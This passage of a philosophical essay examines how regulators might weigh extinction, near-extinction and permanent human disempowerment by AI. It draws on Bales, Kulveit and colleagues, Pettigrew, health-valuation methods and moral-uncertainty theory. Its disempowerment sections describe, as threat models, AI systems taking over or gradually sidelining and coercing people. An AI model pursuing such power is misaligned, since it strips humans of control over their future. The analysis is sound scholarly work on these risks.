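A regulator could also avoid putting extinction and smaller disasters on the same scale. It might cap the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.05 percent and separately require the tail average for all other disasters to stay below two billion deaths. Policy A, with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, would fail the cap but meet the second limit, because its other dangers have a tail average of nine million deaths. If the survivors of near-extinction were certain to recover, policy B would pass the cap but fail the second limit, with a tail average of 3.965 billion deaths.

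The regulator can reject both policies without deciding how much worse extinction is than near-extinction. But if it had to choose one of them, the two limits would not help. The limits also don't reward improvements once a policy passes. A project with a 0.049 percent chance of extinction satisfies the cap just as well as one with a 0.001 percent chance.

The two limits imply an exchange rate between extinction and other disasters even when a policy can meet both. Suppose a developer finds the cheapest plan that meets both limits exactly. Reducing the chance of extinction by another 1 in 100,000 would cost $2 billion, and reducing the tail average by another 100 million deaths would cost $1 billion. These marginal costs are the limits' *shadow prices*, the amounts the developer would save if the regulator loosened each limit slightly.

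If the regulator loosened the cap by 1 in 100,000, the developer could spend the $2 billion it saved on reducing the tail average by 200 million deaths. By keeping both limits where they are, the regulator in effect treats these two changes as equally important. In a single tail average over the worst 1 percent of cases, a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction would make up a thousandth of the tail. Extinction would therefore need a score of 200 billion deaths, about 25 times that of near-extinction, to match. More generally, as long as catastrophes of all kinds fill less than 1 percent of cases, the implied score is

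*E* = *λ*ₚ / (100*λ*ₜ),

where *λ*ₚ is the shadow price per unit of probability and *λ*ₜ is the shadow price per death in the tail average.

The regulator may never have intended this exchange rate. If preventing extinction became half as expensive, the implied score would fall to 100 billion deaths, although nobody's values had changed. If the developer could meet the cap without extra effort, the cap's shadow price would be zero, as if a slightly higher chance of extinction did not matter. The calculation is still a useful check. A regulator that thinks extinction is only five times as bad as near-extinction, but finds that its limits imply a ratio of 25, should consider loosening the cap and tightening the limit on other disasters.

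Strict priority sets the exchange rate at infinity, so the regulator always chooses the policy with the lowest chance of extinction and considers other harms only when policies tie. Exact ties are rare, so other harms would almost never affect the choice. A policy with a 0.0999 percent chance of extinction and the near-certain death of 99 percent of humanity would beat a policy whose only danger was a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Like strict priority, a cap on the probability of extinction lets no other benefit make up for exceeding it, but it gives extinction no further weight once a policy complies.

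Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem with infinite value. They imagine descendants who are almost certain that nobody can achieve an infinitely good outcome. If any chance of such an outcome takes priority, these people will keep devoting nearly all their resources to looking for one instead of building a utopia. A society that gave strict priority to survival could likewise keep making sacrifices for smaller and smaller reductions in the chance of extinction.

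Strict priority might be less extreme in practice than it sounds. A near-extinction would leave humanity more vulnerable, so a regulator trying to prevent extinction would usually try to prevent near-extinction too. Beckstead and Thomas consider a similar defence of pursuing infinite value, that helping future civilisation flourish may be the best policy whether or not infinite value is possible. They reply that the reasons for the policy would still be strange. Under strict priority, the main reason to prevent a near-extinction would be that the survivors might later die out, and the 7.92 billion deaths would matter only as a tie-breaker.

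## Where does permanent disempowerment belong on the scale?

Every comparison so far has depended on who dies and who is never born. Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future for good, might not kill anyone or prevent anyone from being born.

A third policy brings this outcome into the running example:

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
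| Ten-million-death disaster | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Near-extinction | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Disempowerment without deaths | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

A death count gives C a tail average of 5 million, against 809 million for A and 3.965 billion for B, so C looks by far the best. Let *M* be the score of disempowerment, again with near-extinction at 1. C is then worse than B whenever *M* is above 1, since the two policies are otherwise identical. It is worse than A whenever

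*M* > 0.2*R* + 0.8*s*,

which is about a fifth of extinction's score, because disempowerment under C is five times as likely as extinction under A. Apollo Research thought disempowerment too uncertain to score separately, but a regulator who leaves it out in effect sets *M* at zero and chooses C.

### Ways of losing power

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* separates three meanings of disempowerment: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach also has power over the team, but the players consent to it and benefit from it. Incapacitation takes away people's power to build good lives, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape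 civilisation.

Permanent disempowerment is disenfranchisement that never ends. Its score depends heavily on whether it comes with domination or incapacitation.

AI systems can gain power without humans losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. Bales thinks serious human losses become plausible mainly if some AI systems have very broad goals. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no end date, could always use more resources, including those people need to live, while one whose goal is to give advice on a single share trade within the next minute needs few. Bales considers the case for expecting such extreme goals speculative, and he mostly leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment would be.

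*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to disempowerment that requires no seizure of power. Companies and governments now serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments could neglect people without losing much. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

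The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Competition also makes it hard for anyone to keep humans in charge, since a company that does so may lose to one that hands control to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while nearly all economic activity comes to serve AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy looks wealthy.

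### What there is to lose

Any deaths on the way to disempowerment can count toward the score like any other deaths. A violent takeover that killed two billion people would score 0.25 from those deaths alone.

Disempowerment may also lead to deaths later. Bales points out that people who care whether humanity continues make many of today's decisions, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end in extinction. If disempowerment soon led to extinction a fifth of the time, policy C would carry the same 0.1 percent chance of extinction as policy A. The two policies would then be about equally bad whatever the severity ratio, even if disempowerment did no other harm.

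Living standards and self-government are harder to convert into deaths. One way is to estimate the share of the value of their remaining lives that people would lose. If eight billion people each lost a tenth, that would equal 800 million deaths, and *M* would be about 0.1. If only people now alive count, C becomes worse than A once they lose about a fifth of that value, and worse than B only if they lose 99 percent.

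I don't expect people to agree on how much self-government is worth on this measure. Many people live contentedly under governments they cannot influence, while others have risked their lives for the vote. People under dictators can at least hope that the regime will fall, or that people elsewhere will do better, and permanent disempowerment would rule out both hopes.

The remaining loss is in the future's value. Let *u* be the share of that value that disempowerment destroys. The table shows how large *u* has to be before C becomes the worse policy, assuming living people lose nothing. The last column also assumes that near-extinction destroys 1 percent of the future's value on average, because survivors sometimes fail to recover.

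| Value of the future, in deaths | C worse than A | C worse than B, recovery certain | C worse than B, 1% of future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| 800 billion | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| 10¹⁶ | 20% | 0.00008% | 1% |

When the future is very valuable, the comparison between near-extinction and disempowerment depends mainly on which destroys the larger share of the future, and the deaths in a near-extinction hardly affect it. Near-extinction might destroy a few percent of the future on average, so anyone who thinks disempowerment would deprive humanity of a tenth of a long future should prefer B to C, even though B has a 0.5 percent chance of killing 7.92 billion people.

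These figures apply only if the loss of power is permanent. If humans might regain control, a regulator should enter temporary and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, just as near-extinction needs separate entries with and without recovery.

### Lost potential

Permanent disempowerment belongs close to extinction if the worst thing about extinction is the loss of what humanity could have become. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Ord, argue that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends. That holds even if the quality of life never falls below today's level.

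Suppose disempowerment destroys the entire value of the future but kills nobody. If losing that value is as bad as 32 billion deaths, disempowerment scores 80 percent as high as extinction, and this rises to 99 percent if the loss is as bad as 800 billion deaths. Policy C is by far the worst of the three in both cases.

But it is not obvious how much potential humanity had to lose. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and building a flourishing society, while AI systems create a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone out of minimal concern for people, or because human weapons made taking it too risky. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives covers only the Earth, so by that measure humanity might lose none of them. If the estimate included the galaxy, humanity would lose nearly all of its potential future lives, and the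 same event would score close to extinction.

The placement also depends on why the future matters. People who agree with Frick that humanity has value for its own sake can score disempowerment as far less bad than extinction, since humanity would still exist. For those who care most about unfinished science, the score depends on whether they want humans to be the ones who finish it, since AI systems might do so instead.

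### Living well without power

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues reply that a loss of relative power need not hurt anyone. The aristocracy lost much of its influence through the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. In a world run by AI systems, humans could live off their shares, land and other property, much as retired people do now. Each of us is already helpless against the rest of society, and we rely on laws for protection.

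Humans could grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If they owned everything at first, and their wealth then grew by 3 percent a year while the whole economy grew by 10 percent, after 50 years they would be more than four times as rich but own less than 4 percent of the total.

AI systems might also have selfish reasons not to attack people. Bales notes that war harms even the winner, so nations often gain more by trading with each other than by fighting. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from humans and from any other AI systems that humans controlled.

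The historical comparison is less comforting than it looks. The children of aristocrats could become lawyers or manufacturers and vote like everyone else. Retired people have allies in their working relatives and in voters who expect to retire. Humans without economic or political power would have no such allies, and their property would be safe only as long as someone else chose to enforce the law. They would also have to outbid AI systems for scarce land and energy, so they might not be able to buy more of what they needed even as their wealth grew.

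Permanence makes this worse, because if the protections had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, they would have a 63 percent chance of failing within 1,000 years. The peaceful picture therefore supports a low score better for the first few generations than forever. Someone who counts only people now alive can accept that picture fairly easily, and on that view C may well be the best policy.

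### If the successors matter

AI systems might have lives that go well or badly. The definition of existential catastrophe that Bales quotes from Bostrom concerns the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include them. On a total view that counts every being with welfare, the loss from disempowerment is the value of the future humans would have made minus the value of the one AI systems make instead. If the two futures are equally good, disempowerment scores zero, and if the AI systems' future is better, it scores below zero, which makes it preferable to no catastrophe.

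Bales separates two questions that this calculation treats as one. If a mixed society already existed and its AI members had moral status, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, because there were more of them. It would not follow that people still deciding whether to create such a society should aim for it. The distinction matters little to a total utilitarian, because a good life adds the same value whether or not anyone has decided to create it. It matters a great deal on a person-affecting view, because AI systems that never exist lose nothing, so the prospect of their happiness cannot make up for what living people would lose.

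Nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences, and how C compares with A and B depends heavily on the answer. Suppose that either their lives would fully replace the lost value, or they would feel nothing and the whole future would be lost. If the future is worth 32 billion deaths, C is better than A and B only when the chance of full replacement is above about 75 percent. If the future is worth 10¹⁶ deaths and near-extinction always ends in recovery, C is better than B only when that chance is above 99.9999 percent. On a total view, someone would have to be very confident that AI successors would have good lives to justify choosing C.

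### Worse than extinction

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is about powerlessness, but farmed animals often suffer as well. If disempowered people had lives that were worse than not existing and could not escape them, permanent disempowerment would be worse than extinction.

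Bales suggests that coercion is most likely when AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but still need human labour or have reason to fear resistance, because only then would they gain from controlling people. He doubts we can assume that this middle range of power exists. Systems that needed nothing from people might take their resources or ignore them, and neither obviously leads to lasting misery. A small group of humans could also cause lasting misery by using AI to rule everyone else.

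How far above extinction we should place lasting misery depends on the scale's zero point. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He values a billion-year happy future at 10¹⁹, a middling one at 10¹¹ and a billion-year miserable one at −10¹⁹, where one unit is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

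If "no catastrophe" means the long happy future, extinction loses 10¹⁹ and lasting misery loses twice that. If it means the middling future, extinction loses only 10¹¹, and lasting misery is about 100 million times as bad. A one-in-a-billion chance of lasting misery would then count as much as a 10 percent chance of extinction, so misery would dominate extinction just as extinction dominates smaller disasters when the score includes 10¹⁶ future lives.

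Even if lasting misery scores only twice as bad as extinction, a tail average can favor a policy that is far more likely to cause extinction. Suppose extinction scores 100 and lasting misery 200. One policy has a 1 percent chance of misery and no other danger, so its worst 1 percent of cases average 200. Another has a 0.9 percent chance of misery and a 50 percent chance of extinction. Its worst 1 percent of cases average 190, so it looks safer by this measure, even though it averages 51.8 over all cases and the first policy averages 2.

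### A risk-averse case for extinction

Pettigrew shows that a much milder form of risk aversion can lead to a similar result. He gives the futures these values and probabilities:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower or raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures change in proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction is better in expectation, and is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

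Pettigrew replaces expected value with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets people give bad outcomes extra weight. The weight on an outcome is

*r*(chance of an outcome at least as good) − *r*(chance of a better one),

where *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the weights are ordinary probabilities. Pettigrew uses *r*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ with *k* at 1.5 or more. At 1.5, a birdwatcher would accept a guaranteed 36 new species, but not 35, in place of an even chance of 100 or none, which is cautious but hardly strange.

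The effect on very small probabilities is large. When *k* is 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor does better by making extinction more likely. With these probabilities, the better choice switches when *k* is about 1.4.

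A tail average fits the same formula. It is the average over the worst 1 percent of cases if *r*(*x*) is zero up to 0.99 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Buchak's theory excludes this function because it is flat for most of its length, so improvements in the best 99 percent of cases do not affect the result. In Pettigrew's example, the tail average gives no weight to the long happy future. Extinction and misery already fill the worst 1 percent, so raising the chance of extinction does not lower the score, while any reduction in the chance of misery raises it.

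### Replies to Pettigrew

The probability of lasting misery is the easiest number to dispute. A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, Pettigrew's online version of the argument, doubted that such a future could be as likely as 1 in 10 million. The commenter argued that rulers with enough control to stop their victims from escaping through suicide could presumably make them content instead. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living when their lives are not worth living, but agreed that the result is fairly sensitive to this probability.

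Pettigrew's formula shows how sensitive his argument is to the probability of misery. If misery is ten times less likely, *k* has to be about 1.9 instead of 1.4. If it is 100 times less likely, *k* has to exceed 200, because the almost certain middling future then outweighs the misery. No reasonable person is that cautious. The objection therefore works well against Pettigrew's argument, but it does not solve the problem for a tail average whose worst 1 percent already consists of extinction and misery.

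Valuing the happy future differently can also change the result. Art, science and love might add value to it beyond the pleasure they bring, while nothing makes the miserable future correspondingly worse. Pettigrew finds that at *k* = 1.5, extinction still ranks higher unless these goods make the happy future at least about 2.5 times as valuable. At *k* = 1.6, it ranks higher even if they make the happy future eight times as valuable. Adding value for humanity's mere existence could have a similar effect, but he thinks humans matter because of what they can do and become, and they never fulfill that potential in the miserable future.

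Assuming that pain and pleasure are equally strong may instead be too optimistic. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an earlier draft, notes that if pain can be worse than pleasure is good, even expected-value reasoning might favour extinction. With the probabilities in the table, that would require misery to be about 100 times as bad as happiness is good.

Many people will take the conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong. In the discussion of *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a critic remarked that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world over a 1-in-10-million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future was far more likely. This is a problem for Buchak's theory, which owes much of its appeal to matching how ordinary people treat risk. Pettigrew replied that maximizing expected value also has strange implications for the far future, such as letting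 a million people die to raise humanity's chance of a billion-year future by 1 in 100 trillion. He remains agnostic about whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give an example that makes the theory look worse. There is a 30 percent chance that civilisations on both Earth and a nearby planet become dystopias, and a 70 percent chance that both become utopias. A risk-averse person with *k* = 2 thinks the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity can end itself now, or it can wait for technology that has a 50 percent chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too, and then end itself either way. Waiting can only help to avoid the gamble, yet the theory favours extinction now. This is because waiting adds a middling outcome, in which neither planet has a civilisation, and that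 outcome takes more weight from the best result than from the worst, so aversion to risk is not the same as a concern to prevent suffering.

Pettigrew has a second argument, which would apply even to people who do not mind risk. He imagines eight climbers on one rope, whose leader must decide whether to cross a dangerous section to reach the summit. Five want to go on and three do not. He thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone making a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. By the same reasoning, if many people in every possible future are risk-averse, we should be risk-averse on their behalf.

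Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler principle explains the climbing case, namely that people should not expose others to serious risks without their consent. They also show that deferring to future people's attitudes can be unworkable, because our choices affect who those people are. Suppose a woman could have a cautious child now, with equal chances of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a bold child later who is certain to be merely satisfied. A cautious attitude to risk favours waiting, while a bold one favours having a child now, so if she defers to the attitude of whichever child she has, she should have had the other.

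They make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, who may have reason to follow the risk attitudes of the people they act for. This exception might cover a regulator, which could justify extra caution on behalf of living citizens, but it gives no guidance about people whose existence depends on the regulator's decision.

Their practical objections are the most persuasive. Anyone who wants to prevent lasting misery can work on its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of misery with a chance of a middling or happy future than with a chance of extinction. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, so the realistic methods are violent or reckless, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and a rush to build dangerous AI. Hastening extinction could also backfire, because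 an AI meant to end humanity might instead disempower it and produce the misery that the plan was supposed to prevent.

A regulator can't always choose the better alternative, because the available policies may differ only in how they trade misery against extinction. Once these two outcomes fill the tail, a regulator who ranks policies by their tail average will accept almost any increase in extinction risk for a slightly lower chance of misery. A separate cap on the probability of extinction would prevent that trade without requiring anyone to decide whether misery is twice as bad as extinction or 100 million times as bad.

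## How could the numbers be obtained when people disagree?

Severity scores have to come from somebody's judgement. Health economists ask people how bad it is to be paralysed or severely depressed compared with being dead, and regulators could adapt their methods to catastrophes.

### Questions that yield a ratio

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble between a better one and a worse one. For catastrophes, the choice could be between certain near-extinction and a gamble with a probability *p* of extinction and otherwise no catastrophe. The interviewer varies *p* until the person is indifferent. Near-extinction scores 1 and the gamble scores *p* × *R* on average, so

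*R* = 1/*p*.

Someone who is indifferent when the chance of extinction is 20 percent has a severity ratio of 5. Someone who counts only present deaths should accept any chance of extinction below 99 percent, while someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives should refuse any above about one in 1.26 million. Answers that small would mean little, because people find probabilities hard to handle, as *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes in its review of the methods.

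A person trade-off replaces chances with numbers of people. Health researchers ask how many cases of an illness someone would have to prevent to do as much good as preventing a given number of deaths. To apply this to extinction, we could imagine several inhabited planets like the Earth. Someone who is indifferent between saving one planet from extinction and saving five from near-extinction treats extinction as five times as bad, a ratio of 5. This method involves no risk, but it changes the question slightly, because the extinction of one planet does not end all science or art if others are inhabited. People who care about those things might give a lower ratio than they would for the only inhabited planet.

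The third method is to compare the differences directly. Schubert and colleagues asked which step was greater, from no catastrophe to mass death or from mass death to extinction. Researchers could also ask how many times greater it was. If the second step is four times the first, extinction is five times as bad as mass death, a ratio of 5. Researchers could also ask people to mark near-extinction on a line that runs from no catastrophe to extinction. A mark a fifth of the way along gives a ratio of 5, but on a ten-centimetre line, a ratio of a million would put the mark a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from the no-catastrophe end. According to *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, researchers generally think trade-offs fit the theory of utility better than marks on a line do.

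If people had stable views and understood every question, the methods would give different results only where risk or the imaginary planets affected people's answers. In health research, results differ between methods by much more than such effects would explain.

### What health researchers found

The Global Burden of Disease study measures ill health in lost years of healthy life. To count illness and early death in the same unit, it gives each condition a *disability weight*, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. In 1996, a panel of ten medical experts valued 483 conditions. They used person trade-offs for a few and placed the rest on a rating scale.

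Critics objected to the choice of panel and the methods, so the 2010 study asked 30,230 people in 167 countries an easier question, which of two people was healthier. Each answer only ranks two conditions, but a statistical model can estimate the distance between them from how often people disagree. The more people agree that one condition is worse than the other, the further apart the model places them.

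The model still doesn't show where death falls on the scale, so the researchers added questions comparing two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 rapid deaths, and the other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 cases of a lifelong illness. A person who thinks 1,000 deaths are as bad as 5,000 cases gives the illness a weight of 0.2, where death counts as 1.

Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, repeated the exercise online in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The simple comparisons worked well, with correlations between countries of 0.86 to 0.94, but the questions about programmes did not. When the number of cases prevented rose from 1,500 to 10,000, many more people should have chosen the second programme, but the share who did rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents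 and 19 among the most educated. Haagsma and colleagues dropped these answers and fitted their results to the 2010 weights instead. A later Dutch study, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, also took its anchors from the global study.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to measure the severity ratio, because asking for that ratio is more like asking about programmes than asking which person is healthier. Asking people to rank catastrophes would not help. Most participants in Schubert and colleagues' study ranked extinction worst, and when nearly everyone agrees on the order, researchers can infer from the statistical model only that the distance is large.

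People can also agree on which outcomes are worse but disagree widely about how much worse they are. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a high correlation between Japanese and global weights, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. In *Review of disability weight studies*, Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) compared 22 sets of weights and found values for severe depression from 0.147 to 0.83. A year lost to death is 6.8 times as bad as a year of severe depression at the lower value and 1.2 times as bad at the higher. The studies did not describe the condition identically (the highest value includes psychotic symptoms), but a similar spread in the severity ratio would be enough to change the choice between policies A and B, which reverses at a ratio of five.

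### States worse than death

Some people think certain conditions are worse than being dead, just as a future of lasting misery could be worse than extinction. Health researchers usually value such conditions with a time trade-off. For conditions better than death, they find the number of healthy years, *x*, that a person thinks is as good as ten years with the condition, and the value is *x*/10. (Here 1 is full health and 0 is death, the reverse of a disability weight.)

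This cannot give a negative value, so researchers need another question for conditions worse than death. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes the usual one. The person compares immediate death with 10 − *x* years in the condition followed by *x* years of full health, and the value at the point of indifference is

−*x* / (10 − *x*).

Suppose one person says that three months with the condition would cancel out the benefit of the nine years and nine months of health that followed. That answer gives the condition a value of −9.75/0.25, or −39. If 39 other people said the condition was as good as full health, which has a value of 1, the average of all 40 answers would be zero.

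Researchers usually avoid this by replacing each negative value *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*), which turns −39 into −0.975 and raises the average of the same 40 answers from zero to 0.95. The conversion keeps the answers in order, but nothing the respondents said justifies it. *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol* explains that newer surveys use a different question that limits values to between −1 and 1 from the start.

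It is also doubtful whether positive and negative values belong on one scale. *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation* points to a gap around zero in the data from an influential earlier study, which suggests that people think differently when the question changes at that point. *Time trade-off* cites a literature review which found that many researchers leave out conditions worse than death. A regulator who asked the public about lasting misery would face the same choice between leaving it out, letting a few extreme answers decide the result, and setting a minimum value that respondents had not chosen.

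### Counting caution twice

Standard gambles have a further problem when the scores go into a tail average. Suppose Ana thinks extinction is about three and a half times as bad as near-extinction, but she dislikes risk. She might accept at most a 20 percent chance of extinction to avoid certain near-extinction, which gives a ratio of 5, with the extra 1.5 coming from her caution.

If the regulator then averages the score over all cases, the result reproduces the choices she would make. A tail average adds caution that she does not have, and it conflicts with the answer used to set the score. She was indifferent between certain near-extinction and a 20 percent chance of extinction, but the worst 1 percent of cases average 1 under the first option and 5 under the second.

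The effect can reverse a choice between policies. By Ana's gamble scores, a 10 percent chance of near-extinction has an expected loss of 0.10 and a 1 percent chance of extinction has an expected loss of 0.05, so the first is twice as bad. By the tail average, the second is five times as bad as the first. Policies with at most a 1 percent chance of any catastrophe, such as A and B, rank in the same order under both measures.

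One remedy is to keep the gamble scores and average over all cases. This reflects people's own attitudes to risk, but it drops the tail average. A regulator might have reasons to be more cautious than the public, such as unreliable probabilities, and would then have to defend the extra caution openly.

Another option is to keep the tail average and obtain the scores from questions that don't involve risk, such as the one about planets. However, the answers to such questions are of poor quality, as the European survey showed.

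A regulator could also try to remove the caution from the gamble answers. Under Lara Buchak's theory, which Pettigrew used in his argument about extinction, a person's attitude to risk is a function *r*, and the severity ratio is

*R* = 1 / [1 − *r*(1 − *p*)].

With *r*(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵, which describes Pettigrew's mildly cautious birdwatcher, indifference at 20 percent gives a ratio of 3.5 instead of 5. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², it gives 2.8. This correction requires measuring each person's attitude to risk separately, and an attitude measured with birds or money may not carry over to the end of humanity. These measurements would also show how unusual the tail average is as an attitude to risk. A person who judged options by their worst 1 percent, and who thought extinction five times as bad as near-extinction, would refuse any chance of extinction above 0.2 percent even if the alternative were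 certain near-extinction.

### Why the average depends on the unit

Better questions would not remove moral disagreement. Suppose a regulator gives equal credence to two views. The first includes only present deaths, which gives a severity ratio of 1.01. The second also includes 10¹⁶ future lives and the assumption that survivors of near-extinction always recover, which raises the ratio to about 1.26 million.

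If near-extinction scores 1 on both views, extinction scores 1.01 on one and 1.26 million on the other, for an average of about 630,000. But if extinction scores 1 on both views, near-extinction scores 0.99 on one and less than a millionth on the other. The average is then 0.495, which makes extinction only about twice as bad as near-extinction. Both calculations use the same views and credences, yet policy A is worse under one and policy B is worse under the other.

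The choice of unit is arbitrary within a single view, but across two views it implies how much is at stake on one compared with the other. Setting near-extinction at 1 on both views implies that 7.92 billion deaths are equally bad on both, and that extinction adds a vast further loss on the second. Setting extinction at 1 instead implies that extinction is equally bad on both, and that 7.92 billion deaths are almost trivial on the second.

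Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare a population of 4 people with an average well-being of 50 to one of 16 people with an average of 25. The first is better by 25 points on the average view, and the second is better by 200 points on the total view, so giving the views equal weight favours the second. If we write the average view's scores in units a million times smaller, the 25-point difference becomes 25 million points and the first population wins. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons between theories are meaningless.

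### Following the view with more at stake

The most popular proposal, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. We score each option on each view, weight the scores by our credence in the view and choose the option with the best average. The scores need a common unit, and for the two views here a natural candidate is the death of someone now alive. Both views give weight to the well-being of people now alive and differ only on whether future people count too, so we can assume that such a death is equally bad on both. This fixes the score for near-extinction.

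Greaves and Ord consider a choice between a small benefit for present people and a lower risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the margin by which the total view favours lowering the risk grows without limit, while the margin by which each rival view they consider favours the benefit stays below some bound. The total view therefore determines the choice if that population is large enough, however little credence the view has.

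Their numerical example assumes that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people each century. The present generation could give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime well-being to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives and saves 700 million future lives on average, so the net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. The sacrifice is worthwhile if credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of credence in the person-affecting view.

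The effect on the severity ratio is more extreme with 10¹⁶ future lives. A 1 percent credence in the future-lives view gives a ratio of about 12,600, and a credence of four in a million is enough to push it above five. This is fanaticism again, except that a tiny credence in a theory dominates the result instead of a tiny chance of an event. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that some readers will see such results as a reason to reject the method.

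The same mechanism can also work against survival. Critical-level views count a life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds a set level, and the stakes under these views grow with the population, as they do under the total view. Greaves and Ord show that several such views combine into one, with a level equal to the credence-weighted average of theirs. If the well-being of future lives fell below that level, a large future would count heavily against humanity's survival.

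If a person avoids these problems by acting on whichever view they find most credible, a shift in credence from 49 to 51 percent would move the severity ratio from 1.01 to 1,260,000. If their credence is spread over many views, the most credible one may have only 10 percent, and they may choose an option that they are 90 percent sure is much worse.

### Giving each view an equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a common unit that favours no theory, so that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. To show how one theory could dominate, they describe a view on which lying is wrong unless it saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on that view as on utilitarianism, a one-in-a-million credence in the view would be enough to rule out lying to save billions of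 people.

An older proposal, the zero-one rule, gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. For our three outcomes, it fixes extinction at 1 and gives a ratio of about 2. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. Variance reflects all the options, not just the two extremes, and they show that equalising it follows from natural ways of defining "equal say".

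The variance depends on the weight given to each option. The table shows this for the two views, using outcomes in place of options for simplicity. The last column gives the credence in the future-lives view at which the averaged ratio passes five.

| What the two views have in common | Averaged ratio at equal credence | Credence needed for a ratio of five |
|---|---|---|
| Score of near-extinction | 630,000 | 0.0003% |
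| Score of extinction | 2.0 | 80% |
| Variance, with the three outcomes weighted equally | 2.0 | 80% |
| Variance, with weights of 50% on no catastrophe, 49% on near-extinction and 1% on extinction | 6.0 | 44% |

Giving extinction less weight raises the ratio, because most of the weight then falls on outcomes that the future-lives view rates almost equally, and the method compensates by magnifying the differences that remain. The choice of weights can therefore decide between policies A and B. MacAskill and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities the person would assign to options before having any evidence. They also want the variance to cover every decision the person might face, because a method that recalculates it for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. They admit that this would be hard to apply and offer it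 only as an account of what makes a choice right, so a regulator would still need a procedure for choosing.

The principle is also open to doubt, because theories are not people and it is unclear why we should be fair to them. If one theory implies that more is at stake, perhaps it should have more influence. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person takes seriously.

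### Bargaining

Instead of averaging scores, we could treat moral views as negotiators. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It selects the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂,

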